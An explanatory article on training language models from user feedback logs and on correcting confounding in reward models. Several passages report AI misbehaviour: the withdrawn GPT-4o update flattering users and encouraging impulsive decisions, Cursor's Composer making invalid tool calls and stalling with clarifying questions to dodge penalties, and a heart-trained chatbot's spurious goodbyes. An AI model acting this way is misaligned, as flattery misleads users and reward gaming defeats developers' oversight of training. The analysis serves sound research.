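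The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Half got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for the relative gain, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

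This test avoids the problem with texts A and B because it counts clicks on all of an advertiser's new ads together. But advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations, so Meta's system had more versions to choose from. That could account for some of the extra clicks even if the average text was no better. The test also measured clicks, not purchases.

The gain most likely came from the reward model learning real user tastes despite a lot of noise. Divergent delivery may still have distorted some of what it learned. To measure how much any distortion hurt performance, Meta would have to compare AdLlama with a model trained on randomly delivered ads.

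### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta also trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, as only about 0.1% of replies did. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. This correlation in the logs could have an outside cause, since sociable people may give more hearts and also come back more, whatever the chatbot writes.

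They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward. They also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies with "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

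In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users tend to give hearts as they close a conversation. The end of a conversation therefore makes both a goodbye and a heart more likely, just as a low price makes both "affordable" and a booking more likely. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, so in principle it could detect whether a conversation was ending. Yet it gave a high score to "It was nice chatting with you" as a reply to a user who had just said hello. The chatbot version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when users typed gibberish.

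But goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% gain. Even if every added "bye" really doubled a reply's chance of a heart, moving from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would add only about 2% to the total. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot's tone had also become more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role play, relationship support and casual chat. So most of the gain probably reflects a real taste for warmth, at least among the few users who give hearts. (The significance tests treat every prompt as independent, which overstates their precision if a few enthusiastic users give many of the hearts.)

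Selective feedback probably matters here too. Users tend to give hearts in emotional conversations and personal writing, and the reward model was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Hearts probably favour chat over factual answers, the reverse of copying in the earlier example.

The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals. These scores again seem to reflect users' real preferences, since people who ask for something forbidden rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. The share of unsafe replies in their tests still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions trained on hearts.

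Han and colleagues worried that a log of single replies would make it harder to assign credit than a set of pairs. They tested this on a public dataset of paired answers by keeping one random answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. Accuracy fell by only 3%, and the gap shrank with more data. But the test leaves out the main danger, that the prompt can reveal the likely label, because they were equally likely to keep the good or the bad answer to each prompt. In the chatbot's log, a user who writes "thanks, goodnight" is more likely to leave a heart whatever the chatbot replies.

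### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

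Offline evaluations showed no problems, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode shows reward misspecification but doesn't by itself show confounding. When users are assigned to models at random, a better response to the new model can't be due to a different audience. People may have liked being agreed with, as annotators often do. In that case the thumbs ratings measured their immediate taste correctly, and the mistake was to treat that taste as the goal. An experiment that measures the same thing as the reward can't correct that mistake.

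Random assignment doesn't remove selective feedback either. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 users are satisfied with each model, and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a thumbs down. If 5% of satisfied users leave a thumbs up for the old model, it gets 35 up and 30 down, or 54% positive. If flattery raises that 5% to 8%, the new model gets 56 up and 30 down, or 65% positive, though no more people are satisfied. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side choices and usage in its A/B tests, which depend less on who chooses to rate a response. It published no figures for any of these measures, so outsiders can't tell whether more users were satisfied or satisfied users just left more ratings.

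How much the thumbs data contributed is also uncertain. Meta varied the weight on hearts and kept everything else fixed, but OpenAI reported no such comparison for thumbs. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That seems too strong as a general rule, since OpenAI also notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. There is a better case for treating thumbs-up and thumbs-down data differently.

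A deployed model can pick up a strange habit from a reward its developer designed, not only from its users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. The cause was a reward meant to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem. Creature words occurred together with playfulness, and the correlation needed neither an outside cause nor selective feedback. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, partly because later models trained on text that earlier ones had written.

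### Failures that never reached the reward

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Composer on how programmers respond to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. The programmers are therefore reacting to output from the current model or one very close to it. This avoids some of the trouble with old logs, where the model being trained moves away from the texts people reacted to.

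In an A/B test, edits by the new version of Composer were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest and were reported without sample sizes or margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have been happier because of its speed rather than its code.

Two failures during Composer's training are clear cases of selective feedback. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a hard task. A real attempt is then worth −0.4 points on average, while an invalid call loses no points because it is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.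 Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other failure, Composer learned to avoid the penalty for bad code by asking the user to clarify risky requests, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

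Here the policy's own behaviour determined which reactions were missing, rather than users' choices as in the earlier example of copied answers. The gap in the data therefore grew as training went on, and a propensity estimated from an old log would soon have been out of date. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users than with simulated ones, because real users complain. This is plausible for an assistant that stops writing code, but users of the flattering GPT-4o seemed pleased at first.

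### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Users also react in words, by thanking a chatbot or telling it what it got wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from these messages in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot, and LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. The conversations were real, but this was a research experiment, not a deployed product.

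The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each message after the first as praise, a complaint or neither. Complaints included rephrased requests, corrections and requests for more detail. On conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs for only 55% of messages. Only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise were praise.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method raised the probability of answers that drew praise and lowered the probability of answers that drew complaints. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate, either with or without seeing the user's complaint. The table gives the results for WildChat on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

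| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as rewards | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

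Using reactions as rewards helped Mistral but did little for Vicuna, and made it slightly worse on WildBench. Imitating new answers to random prompts, which used no feedback, worked better in all four comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from GPT-4o-mini writing better answers than the two models.

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but much worse results on WildBench, whose questions are more complex and about five times as long. With LMSYS data, it helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and hurt both on WildBench. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. For example, if someone asks for a chart and later complains that the y-axis has no label, the new answer includes the label. The model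 is trained on that answer but sees only the original request, so it learns to add things that nobody asked for.

In a separate test that fits this explanation, a reward model compared answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the user's complaint. When the reward model was given only the original WildChat request, it preferred the answers written with the complaint 9% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it preferred them 44% of the time. So the complaints contained information about what users wanted, but GPT-4o-mini often did as well without it.

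In the LMSYS data, the prompts that led to praise were lower in quality and slightly more toxic than random prompts. Many came from users who tried to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Such praise may be sincere, but it reflects the preferences of users whose aims the developers don't share. Because those aims affect both the prompts and the praise, they can also act as a confounder.

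Noise is the best-supported explanation for the weak results with rewards, but much of it came from GPT-4o-mini's labels rather than the users. The WildReward team had more success with feedback from WildChat. Liu, Zhang and Choi's results are therefore a reason to check how the feedback was extracted before blaming the users. Training on the same conversations with hand-made labels would show how much of the problem remains.

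## Removing measured confounders from the reward

A developer who can't run a live test may still have recorded outside causes of success, such as the price of each home or the topic of each article. Loghmani proposes DeconfoundLM, which estimates how much such a cause contributed to each outcome and subtracts that amount before training the reward model.

### Splitting the outcome into parts

DeconfoundLM treats each recorded outcome as a sum:

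$$y_i = g(T_i, F_i) + h(C_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the text, $F_i$ stands for other features that affect how well the text works, $C_i$ stands for the recorded confounders, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The method then works as follows:

1. The developer decides which recorded variables are confounders.
2. The developer estimates $h$, the confounders' contribution to the outcome.
3. The developer subtracts the estimate from every outcome, leaving $y_i - \hat h(C_i)$.
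4. The reward model learns to predict this remainder.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores.

In the version of the thousand-listing example where "affordable" halves the booking rate of expensive homes, cheap homes without the word in their titles have a booking rate 20 percentage points higher than expensive homes without it. Subtracting 20 points from every cheap home leaves an average of 9.4% for titles with the word and 10% for titles without it. The naive bonus of 13.6 points for the word becomes a penalty of 0.6 points.

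The sign is now right, but the penalty is smaller than the word's true average effect of −2.5 points. This is because the word's effect depends on the price, so the outcome isn't the sum of a title part and a price part. Loghmani points out that a variable can appear in both $g$ and $h$. A reward model that also received the price could learn that the word hurts only expensive homes.

### Estimating the confounder's effect with an instrument

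The second step is the difficult one. If hosts of cheap homes also write better titles, a plain regression of bookings on price includes some of the titles' effect in its estimate of the price effect. Subtracting that estimate from the reward then removes part of what the reward model should learn.

In the experiments, Loghmani used an instrument, which is a variable that shifts the confounder but is related to the outcome in no other way. For example, suppose a city introduces a tax of €10 a night on one side of a street. If homes on that side now cost €10 more and have a booking rate 2 points lower, each euro costs 0.2 points. With $z$ for the instrument and $p$ for the confounder, the estimate is

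$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,p)}.$$

Three conditions have to hold:

- The tax must change prices. If it barely does, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the estimate becomes very noisy.
- The tax must affect bookings only through the price. This fails if hosts respond by adding "affordable" to their titles.
- Homes on the two sides must otherwise be alike. This fails if the taxed side overlooks the river.

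We can check the first condition directly in the log, but judging the other two depends mostly on knowledge of the street and its hosts. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) says that finding valid instruments takes creativity and knowledge from several fields, and investigates whether language models can help.

A valid instrument gives the correct effect of price on bookings even if an unrecorded factor, such as furniture quality, influences both.

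### Simulated headlines about sports teams

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM on sports articles from MIND, a Microsoft collection of English-language news. The headlines were real, but a formula generated the outcomes. A classifier rated how positive each headline was, and the simulation treated this sentiment, $s$, as the headline's quality:

$$y = s + 0.1\,p + \nu$$

The confounder $p$ is popularity, and $\nu$ is noise. Popularity depends on a region score, which is 1 if the headline mentions a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team, 3 for an East Coast team and 0 for no team. In the "separate" scenario, popularity is the region score plus noise $e$. In the "entangled" scenario, it also falls steeply as sentiment rises:

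$$p = \text{region} - 10.5\,s + e$$

The idea is that sad events attract a larger audience.

Loghmani doesn't name the instrument, but the team's region is the only variable in the design that could serve as one. East Coast headlines are 2 points higher in popularity and 0.2 higher in outcome than West Coast headlines, provided the two groups have the same average sentiment. Dividing the outcome difference by the popularity difference gives 0.1, the correct coefficient.

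Each reward model trained on 10,000 headlines, and each policy wrote headlines for 3,000 new articles. The policies started from SmolLM2, the small model from the Monday experiment, already trained to imitate real headlines. The results are averages over five random seeds. The team counts are for West Coast, Central and East Coast teams.

| Reward | Sentiment, separate | Teams named, separate | Sentiment, entangled | Teams named, entangled |
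|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 | 0.476 | 147 / 579 / 613 |
| Raw outcome | 0.727 | 186 / 809 / 1,190 | 0.493 | 125 / 493 / 1,119 |
| Raw outcome, popularity in the prompt | 0.802 | 148 / 509 / 544 | 0.494 | 194 / 756 / 845 |
| Raw outcome, popularity in the final layer | 0.822 | 128 / 440 / 499 | 0.521 | 192 / 718 / 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 138 / 471 / 531 | 0.850 | 126 / 433 / 490 |
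| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 | 0.881 | 121 / 395 / 466 |

In the separate scenario, training on the raw outcome led the policy to write more positive headlines but also to name East Coast teams about twice as often. DeconfoundLM came close to the noisy true reward, and the difference was not statistically significant. But its lead over the two methods that used popularity as an input was also within the margin of error, and the version with popularity in the final layer named slightly fewer teams. Any of the three corrections would have been reasonable here.

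The entangled scenario separates the methods much more clearly. Putting the formula for popularity into the formula for the outcome shows why the raw outcome fails:

$$y = s + 0.1\,(\text{region} - 10.5\,s + e) + \nu = -0.05\,s + 0.1\,\text{region} + 0.1\,e + \nu$$

The direct benefit of sentiment is 1, but the accompanying loss of popularity subtracts 1.05. In the raw data, a more positive headline is therefore slightly worse, while naming an East Coast team adds 0.3. Consistent with these values, the naive policy barely changed sentiment and named many more East Coast teams, although the number varied widely between seeds.

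DeconfoundLM subtracts $\hat\alpha p$, which leaves sentiment with a weight of $10.5\,\hat\alpha - 0.05$. With the correct $\hat\alpha$ of 0.1, the weight is 1. An estimate of 0.05 would leave a weight of about 0.48, so even a poor instrument would have helped. On validation data, the scores from DeconfoundLM's reward model had a correlation of 0.80 with sentiment, the same as those from a reward model trained on true sentiment plus noise. This suggests that the estimate was close to correct.

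### Why popularity as an input didn't help

A reward model that receives both the headline and its popularity has all the information it needs to learn $y = s + 0.1p$. In the entangled scenario, however, another formula fits nearly as well:

$$y \approx -0.05\,s + 0.1\,\text{region}$$

This formula leaves out popularity and gets the region from the team's name, and it is exactly what a naive reward model learns. The two formulas differ only by $0.1e$, where $e$ is the part of popularity that the headline doesn't predict. If the noise figures of 0.5 for $e$ and 0.1 for $\nu$ are standard deviations, the correct formula has a mean squared error of 0.0100 and the wrong one 0.0125. A single pass over the data, which is what Loghmani used, may not be enough training to learn the correct one.

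When inputs are nearly collinear, meaning they almost always change together, the data usually favour the right weights only weakly. Zhao and colleagues make a related observation about recommender systems, citing studies in which giving a model explicit information about the circumstances wasn't enough to make it learn stable relationships.

Each article's popularity also has to stay fixed during reinforcement learning while the policy tries different headlines. If the software recalculated popularity from each new headline, a more positive headline would receive a lower popularity, and even the correct formula would give no credit for sentiment. Loghmani doesn't specify whether the reward model received a fixed or recalculated value, so recalculation could have caused part of the failure.

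Loghmani also reports that these reward models' scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.36 with sentiment. The scores include the contribution of popularity, which is lower for positive headlines, so even a perfect predictor of the outcome would have a slightly negative correlation. The negative correlations therefore don't prove that the models had learned to penalize positive headlines. In the separate scenario, the models with popularity as an input had lower correlations than the naive model (0.49 against 0.53) and still trained better policies.

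Loghmani mentions **double machine learning** as an alternative but didn't test it. One model predicts the outcome from the text, and another predicts the confounder from the text. To avoid overfitting, each prediction comes from a model trained on other records. The developer then regresses the outcome errors on the confounder errors. In the entangled scenario, the popularity error is $e$ and the outcome error is $0.1e + \nu$, so the regression gives a coefficient of 0.1 without an instrument.

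Double machine learning needs accurate predictions, though. Suppose both models miss the same small part of sentiment, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Popularity magnifies this part 10.5 times, and the estimate falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. It also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the confounder and the outcome, an assumption that using an instrument doesn't require.

### Popularity of the topic or of the headline

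The simulation's main weakness is that it calculates popularity from the headline. Taken literally, the formulas imply that adding an East Coast team to a headline makes the article more popular, which raises clicks. Popularity is then a mediator, and subtracting it removes a real benefit.

Under the literal formulas, and assuming that no headline names more than one team, the naive policy's headlines would average 0.12 in the entangled scenario and DeconfoundLM's would average 0.04. The model that only imitated headlines would average 0.08, so DeconfoundLM would have made it worse. In the separate scenario, DeconfoundLM would still score slightly higher than the naive policy, at 0.93 against 0.91.

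The reported success in the entangled scenario therefore holds only if popularity is a property of the article's topic. On that reading, the article is about a popular team or a sad event whatever its headline, and the original headline's region and sentiment are only signs of this. A policy that adds a team's name or a cheerful tone doesn't change the topic, so popularity shouldn't count for or against the headline. Loghmani clearly intends this reading, since the paper describes popularity as a property of the topic. A better simulation would calculate popularity from the body of the article, which exists before anyone writes the headline.

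Both readings are consistent with the same log of headlines, popularity figures and outcomes, so no statistical test on those three columns can distinguish them. The same problem arises in practice with prices and titles. Price is a confounder if hosts set it first and then choose a title to match, but a mediator if they write "affordable" first and then lower the price to match. A log of only the final price and title is consistent with either order, although timestamps for each change would help to tell them apart.

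Adjusting for every recorded variable can also introduce bias. Suppose a site features listings that have either a good title or good photos. Among featured listings, those with poor titles mostly have good photos, so an analyst who compares only featured listings will make poor titles look better than they are. Le and colleagues warn against adjusting for everything and recommend choosing confounders from knowledge of how the data arose, leaving out anything that the text itself influences.

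In Fokoué's diagram of reward hacking, the response influences surface features such as its length, which in turn influence the reward model's score. Fokoué calls these features a "spurious mediator" and proposes using instruments to remove their influence. But if raters really like long answers, length is an ordinary mediator of their ratings, and it is spurious only in that the developers don't want to reward it.

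### Back-door adjustment in Causal DPO

Back-door adjustment handles measured confounders without assuming that their effects are additive. It estimates the outcome separately for each value of the confounder, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population. For the listings, this gives the true average effect of −2.5 points, whereas subtraction gave −0.6. It needs more overlap than subtraction does, because every price group must have enough titles of both kinds.

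Causal DPO, the method that Le and colleagues tried on Reddit votes, applies the same idea to pairs of answers. With $L$ for the recorded choice and $u$ for the confounder, the target is

$$P(L\mid do(x,y_1,y_2)) = \sum_u P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u).$$

Ordinary DPO in effect weights each $u$ by how often it occurs with that prompt and those answers, while the back-door average weights it by how often it occurs overall. This difference can reverse a preference. Suppose 90% of the people who ask about opening locks are testing for safety and the other 10% want help. If a refusal is preferred by 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the ordinary average is 73% in favour of refusing. If the two aims are equally common overall, the back-door average is 45%.

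The back-door average is what we would expect if random users asked about locks. If the same mix of people will keep asking about them, the ordinary average is the better prediction.

Causal DPO also doesn't fully implement the formula. The term $P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)$ requires knowing what people with each value of $u$ would choose. The algorithm instead inserts several values of $u$ into the prompt and labels them all with the one recorded choice. In HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpful and harmless answers, it therefore treats a choice that an annotator made for safety as one made for helpfulness too. As with the random community names, the model learns to ignore $u$, so averaging over $u$ changes nothing and the method targets the same preferences as ordinary DPO.

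A version closer to the formula would train on each pair with its true value of $u$ and average over $u$ only after training. On HH-RLHF, it would have the overlap problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied on the same data, because nearly all choices about dangerous prompts are choices for safety.

The results are mostly positive. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out choices rose for all three models, from 57.4% to 58.2%, 58.2% to 60.2%, and 60.2% to 62.9%. Judging by these percentages, the test set probably had 256 pairs, which would make the gains 2, 5 and 7 pairs. On the Reddit data, accuracy was between 62.9% and 64.5% whether the method sampled two, four or six communities, with no consistent trend.

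Le and colleagues also had other language models judge the trained policies' answers against the preferred answers in each dataset. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, Causal DPO had the highest win rate in five of six comparisons. The exception was on HH-RLHF with the largest policy, Qwen2.5-3B, where Causal DPO lost to both DPO and a variant that adjusts $\beta$ during training. The table shows how much the results for this policy depend on the judge.

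| Data | Judge | DPO | Causal DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-32B | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| HH-RLHF | OpenChat-3.5 | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Reddit | Qwen2.5-32B | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Reddit | Mistral-7B | 48.2% | 62.2% |

On the Reddit data, the gain is half a point with one judge and 14 points with the other. The judges were also asked only which answer was more helpful. In one example from the paper, the winning answer encourages a user who is planning phishing scams to look for a password cracker online. The scores probably improved for some reason other than the removal of confounding, possibly because training on several versions of each prompt reduced overfitting.

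*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) applies back-door adjustment inside a reward model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution. The method finds a feature in the model's internal activity that seems to produce undeserved high scores. It then sets the feature to each of its typical values, records the reward each time, and averages the rewards, weighted by how common each value is. The adjusted reward no longer depends on how strongly the feature was present. But the feature comes from the text of the solution, so it resembles a mediator more than an outside cause. If the feature partly reflects sound reasoning, the averaging also removes its contribution to the reward for that reasoning.

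### Invariance to a confounder

ODIN and other invariance methods, which train a reward model to ignore a feature such as length, offer a different remedy. Loghmani objects that these methods assume

$$f(F, C) = f(F),$$

meaning that the confounder has no effect on the reward. This is too restrictive for business data, in the paper's view, because price and season really do affect sales.

The objection is partly unfair, because training a reward model to ignore price doesn't require assuming that price has no effect on bookings. The reward only has to compare titles for the same home, and $h(C)$ is the same for all of them, so leaving it out doesn't affect the comparison. DeconfoundLM's own reward leaves it out too.

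The objection does apply to methods that force the scores to be statistically unrelated to the confounder. Good titles may be more common on expensive homes because their hosts hire professional writers, and a score that had to be unrelated to price couldn't give those titles full credit. In the entangled simulation, sentiment is strongly correlated with popularity, so a score unrelated to popularity would have to ignore most of the differences in sentiment it should reward. The later workshop version of the paper reports an objective score more than 16% higher for DeconfoundLM than for ODIN and other baselines in this situation. Because the simulation has the correlation that causes these methods trouble, the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

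Invariance is often the more natural choice for length. DeconfoundLM has to estimate how much length contributed to past ratings before removing that contribution, and developers who have decided that length shouldn't count have no other use for the estimate.

### Causes that nobody recorded

These methods can remove only confounders that somebody recorded. The log does not record a host's diligence, for example. Loghmani assumes the noise averages to zero for any combination of the recorded variables, and Le and colleagues assume they have observed every confounder. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) describes this kind of assumption as "strong and untestable".

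An instrument for price doesn't solve this. It gives the right effect of price, but the bookings that remain after subtracting that effect still reflect diligence, and the reward model still attributes the effect of diligence to the wording. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a similar case in which a hidden trait of each user affects both which language model they choose and how they rate its output. In that setting, no amount of logged data can recover the causal value of each model without some randomised data.

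Sensitivity analysis, which goes back at least to 1959, can still show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the first version of the thousand listings, homes with "affordable" in the title are booked 2.04 times as often as the others. If the log didn't contain prices, a hidden yes-or-no trait could account for the whole difference only if it were at least 2.04 times as common among homes with the word as among the others. A trait present in 60% of homes with the word and 50% of the others is only 1.2 times as common, so it couldn't account for the whole difference. Being cheap easily could, because it is 4.9 times as common among homes with the word.

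Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, extend this kind of reasoning to language models. They estimate how well a model will do on a new population of texts by reweighting labelled examples from an old one, and limit the error that missing variables can cause:

$$|\text{error}| \le \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the outcome, and $\nu$, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three numbers depend on the missing variables. $C_Y$ measures how much of the remaining prediction error these variables would explain, $C_D$ measures how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ measures how closely these two effects are correlated. If $\sigma=0.4$, $\nu=1.5$ and the product of the other three is 0.1, the error from omitting these variables is at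 most 0.06.

Nobody can calculate $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$ from the data, but developers can estimate them roughly by leaving out a variable they do have. With the listings, they could drop the neighbourhood from the records and see how much the estimates change. They might then assume that no hidden cause is stronger than the neighbourhood, though one such cause, how careful the host is, could matter more.

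Lin and colleagues also trained models to do well in the worst case that the bound allows. Assuming stronger missing variables improved the results up to a point, then made them worse. The best value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ was about 0.8 for predicting how positive a sentence sounds to readers and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. They found these values using labels for the new texts, which a developer with only a log wouldn't have. They didn't test reward models, but suggest that the approach would work for any objective with the same doubly robust form.

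*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the worst-case approach to policies, with an algorithm that looks for a policy that is safe in the worst environment compatible with the observations. The algorithm consistently did better than a standard method on twelve Atari games with hidden confounders, though game scores are much easier to model than readers' reactions to text. For the listings, a policy of this kind would avoid "affordable" if a plausible hidden cause could explain the word's apparent success. But if the developers allowed for hidden causes of any strength, such a cause could explain the success of almost any wording, and the policy would have little reason to change the titles.

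## Combining logs with randomised data

A small experiment can correct for causes that nobody recorded. If a site picks the titles of some homes at random, those titles don't depend on how diligent the hosts are. In a 2024 paper on human preferences, Lin and colleagues show how to combine such an experiment with a larger log that may be confounded.

### Correcting the log's predictions

An experiment shows texts in proportions that its designers chose, but a policy would write them in other proportions. Importance weighting adjusts for the difference. With $p(t)$ for the probability that the experiment shows text $t$, the value of a policy is

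$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}\left[\frac{\pi(t)}{p(t)}\,Y\right].$$

If the policy writes a title twice as often as the experiment showed it, each reaction to that title counts twice in the estimate. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) trains a policy to raise this estimate.

CPO ignores the log. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model $\hat g$, which predicts how well each text will do. Developers can fit it on a log. The experiment then supplies a correction:

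$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim \pi}\big[\hat g(t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}\left[\frac{\pi(t)}{p(t)}\,\big(Y-\hat g(t)\big)\right]$$

Suppose there are only two titles, one with "affordable" and one without, and they have the booking rates from the thousand-listing example. The experiment shows each title half the time, but the policy would write the "affordable" one 80% of the time.

| | With "affordable" | Without it |
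|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Booking rate predicted from the log | 27.2% | 13.6% |
| Booking rate in the experiment | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Actual minus predicted | −9.7 points | +6.4 points |

The outcome model alone gives the policy an estimated value of $0.8 \times 27.2 + 0.2 \times 13.6 = 24.5\%$. The correction is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times (-9.7) + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 6.4 = -6.5$ points, which brings the estimate down to the policy's true value, $0.8 \times 17.5 + 0.2 \times 20 = 18.0\%$. The weights of 1.6 and 0.4 turn the average error in the experiment into the average error on the policy's own texts, which is the error in the outcome model's estimate.

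Lin and colleagues prove that, given random assignment and overlap, the estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities $p(t)$ or the outcome model is correct. The doubly robust method for missing ratings likewise needs only one of its parts to be correct.

If the developers wrongly believed that the experiment showed "affordable" 60% of the time, their estimate would be 19.6% instead of 18.0%. The same mistake would not bias the estimate if the outcome model were correct, because the model's errors would average zero for each title regardless of how they were weighted. Experimenters normally know the probabilities, so the estimate is usually unbiased, however confounded the log is.

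The log helps by reducing noise, but it can't reduce it much when reactions are yes-or-no. With 1,000 randomised visitors, the estimate in the example has a standard error of 1.4 points with or without the log. Even a perfect outcome model would leave it at 1.4, because most of the noise comes from differences between visitors that no model of titles can predict. In general, the share of the variance that a perfect model removes is at most the highest success rate of any text, so for ads with click-through rates of up to 2%, it removes at most 2%. A log can help more with ratings on a scale, if the text accounts for much of the variation in them.

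### Hate speech, Hong Kong and negated outcomes

Lin and colleagues tested both methods on two datasets with Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta. One dataset contained comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The other came from an experiment using texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong. Each text combined short passages on randomly chosen themes, such as bravery or mistreatment, and readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong.

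They compared the methods with a model that only imitated the texts, and with one trained on the outcome model alone, which is close to ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model. For each comparison, GPT-4 judged which text was better in each of 2,000 pairs, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points.

| Win rate | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against imitation | 51.7% | 52.8% |
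| CPO against outcome model alone | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against imitation | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| DR-CPO against outcome model alone | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

DR-CPO did best on hate speech, though its lead over CPO is within the margin of error. On Hong Kong it did slightly worse than imitation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the outcome model added noise there, since the ratings were hard to predict and the model was only a linear regression on categories of words.

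To imitate extreme confounding, they then fitted the Hong Kong outcome model on negated ratings, so that a 60 became −60 and the most convincing texts looked the worst. DR-CPO still used the true ratings for its correction. They compared each method's policy with a second version of itself over 600 pairs:

| Method | Win rate of the version with true ratings over the version with negated ones |
|---|---|
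| Outcome model alone | 54.6% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% |
| CPO (no outcome model, so both versions used true ratings) | 50.5% |

The method that relied only on the outcome model got worse, as expected, but DR-CPO improved. Lin and colleagues leave the reason for the improvement to future work.

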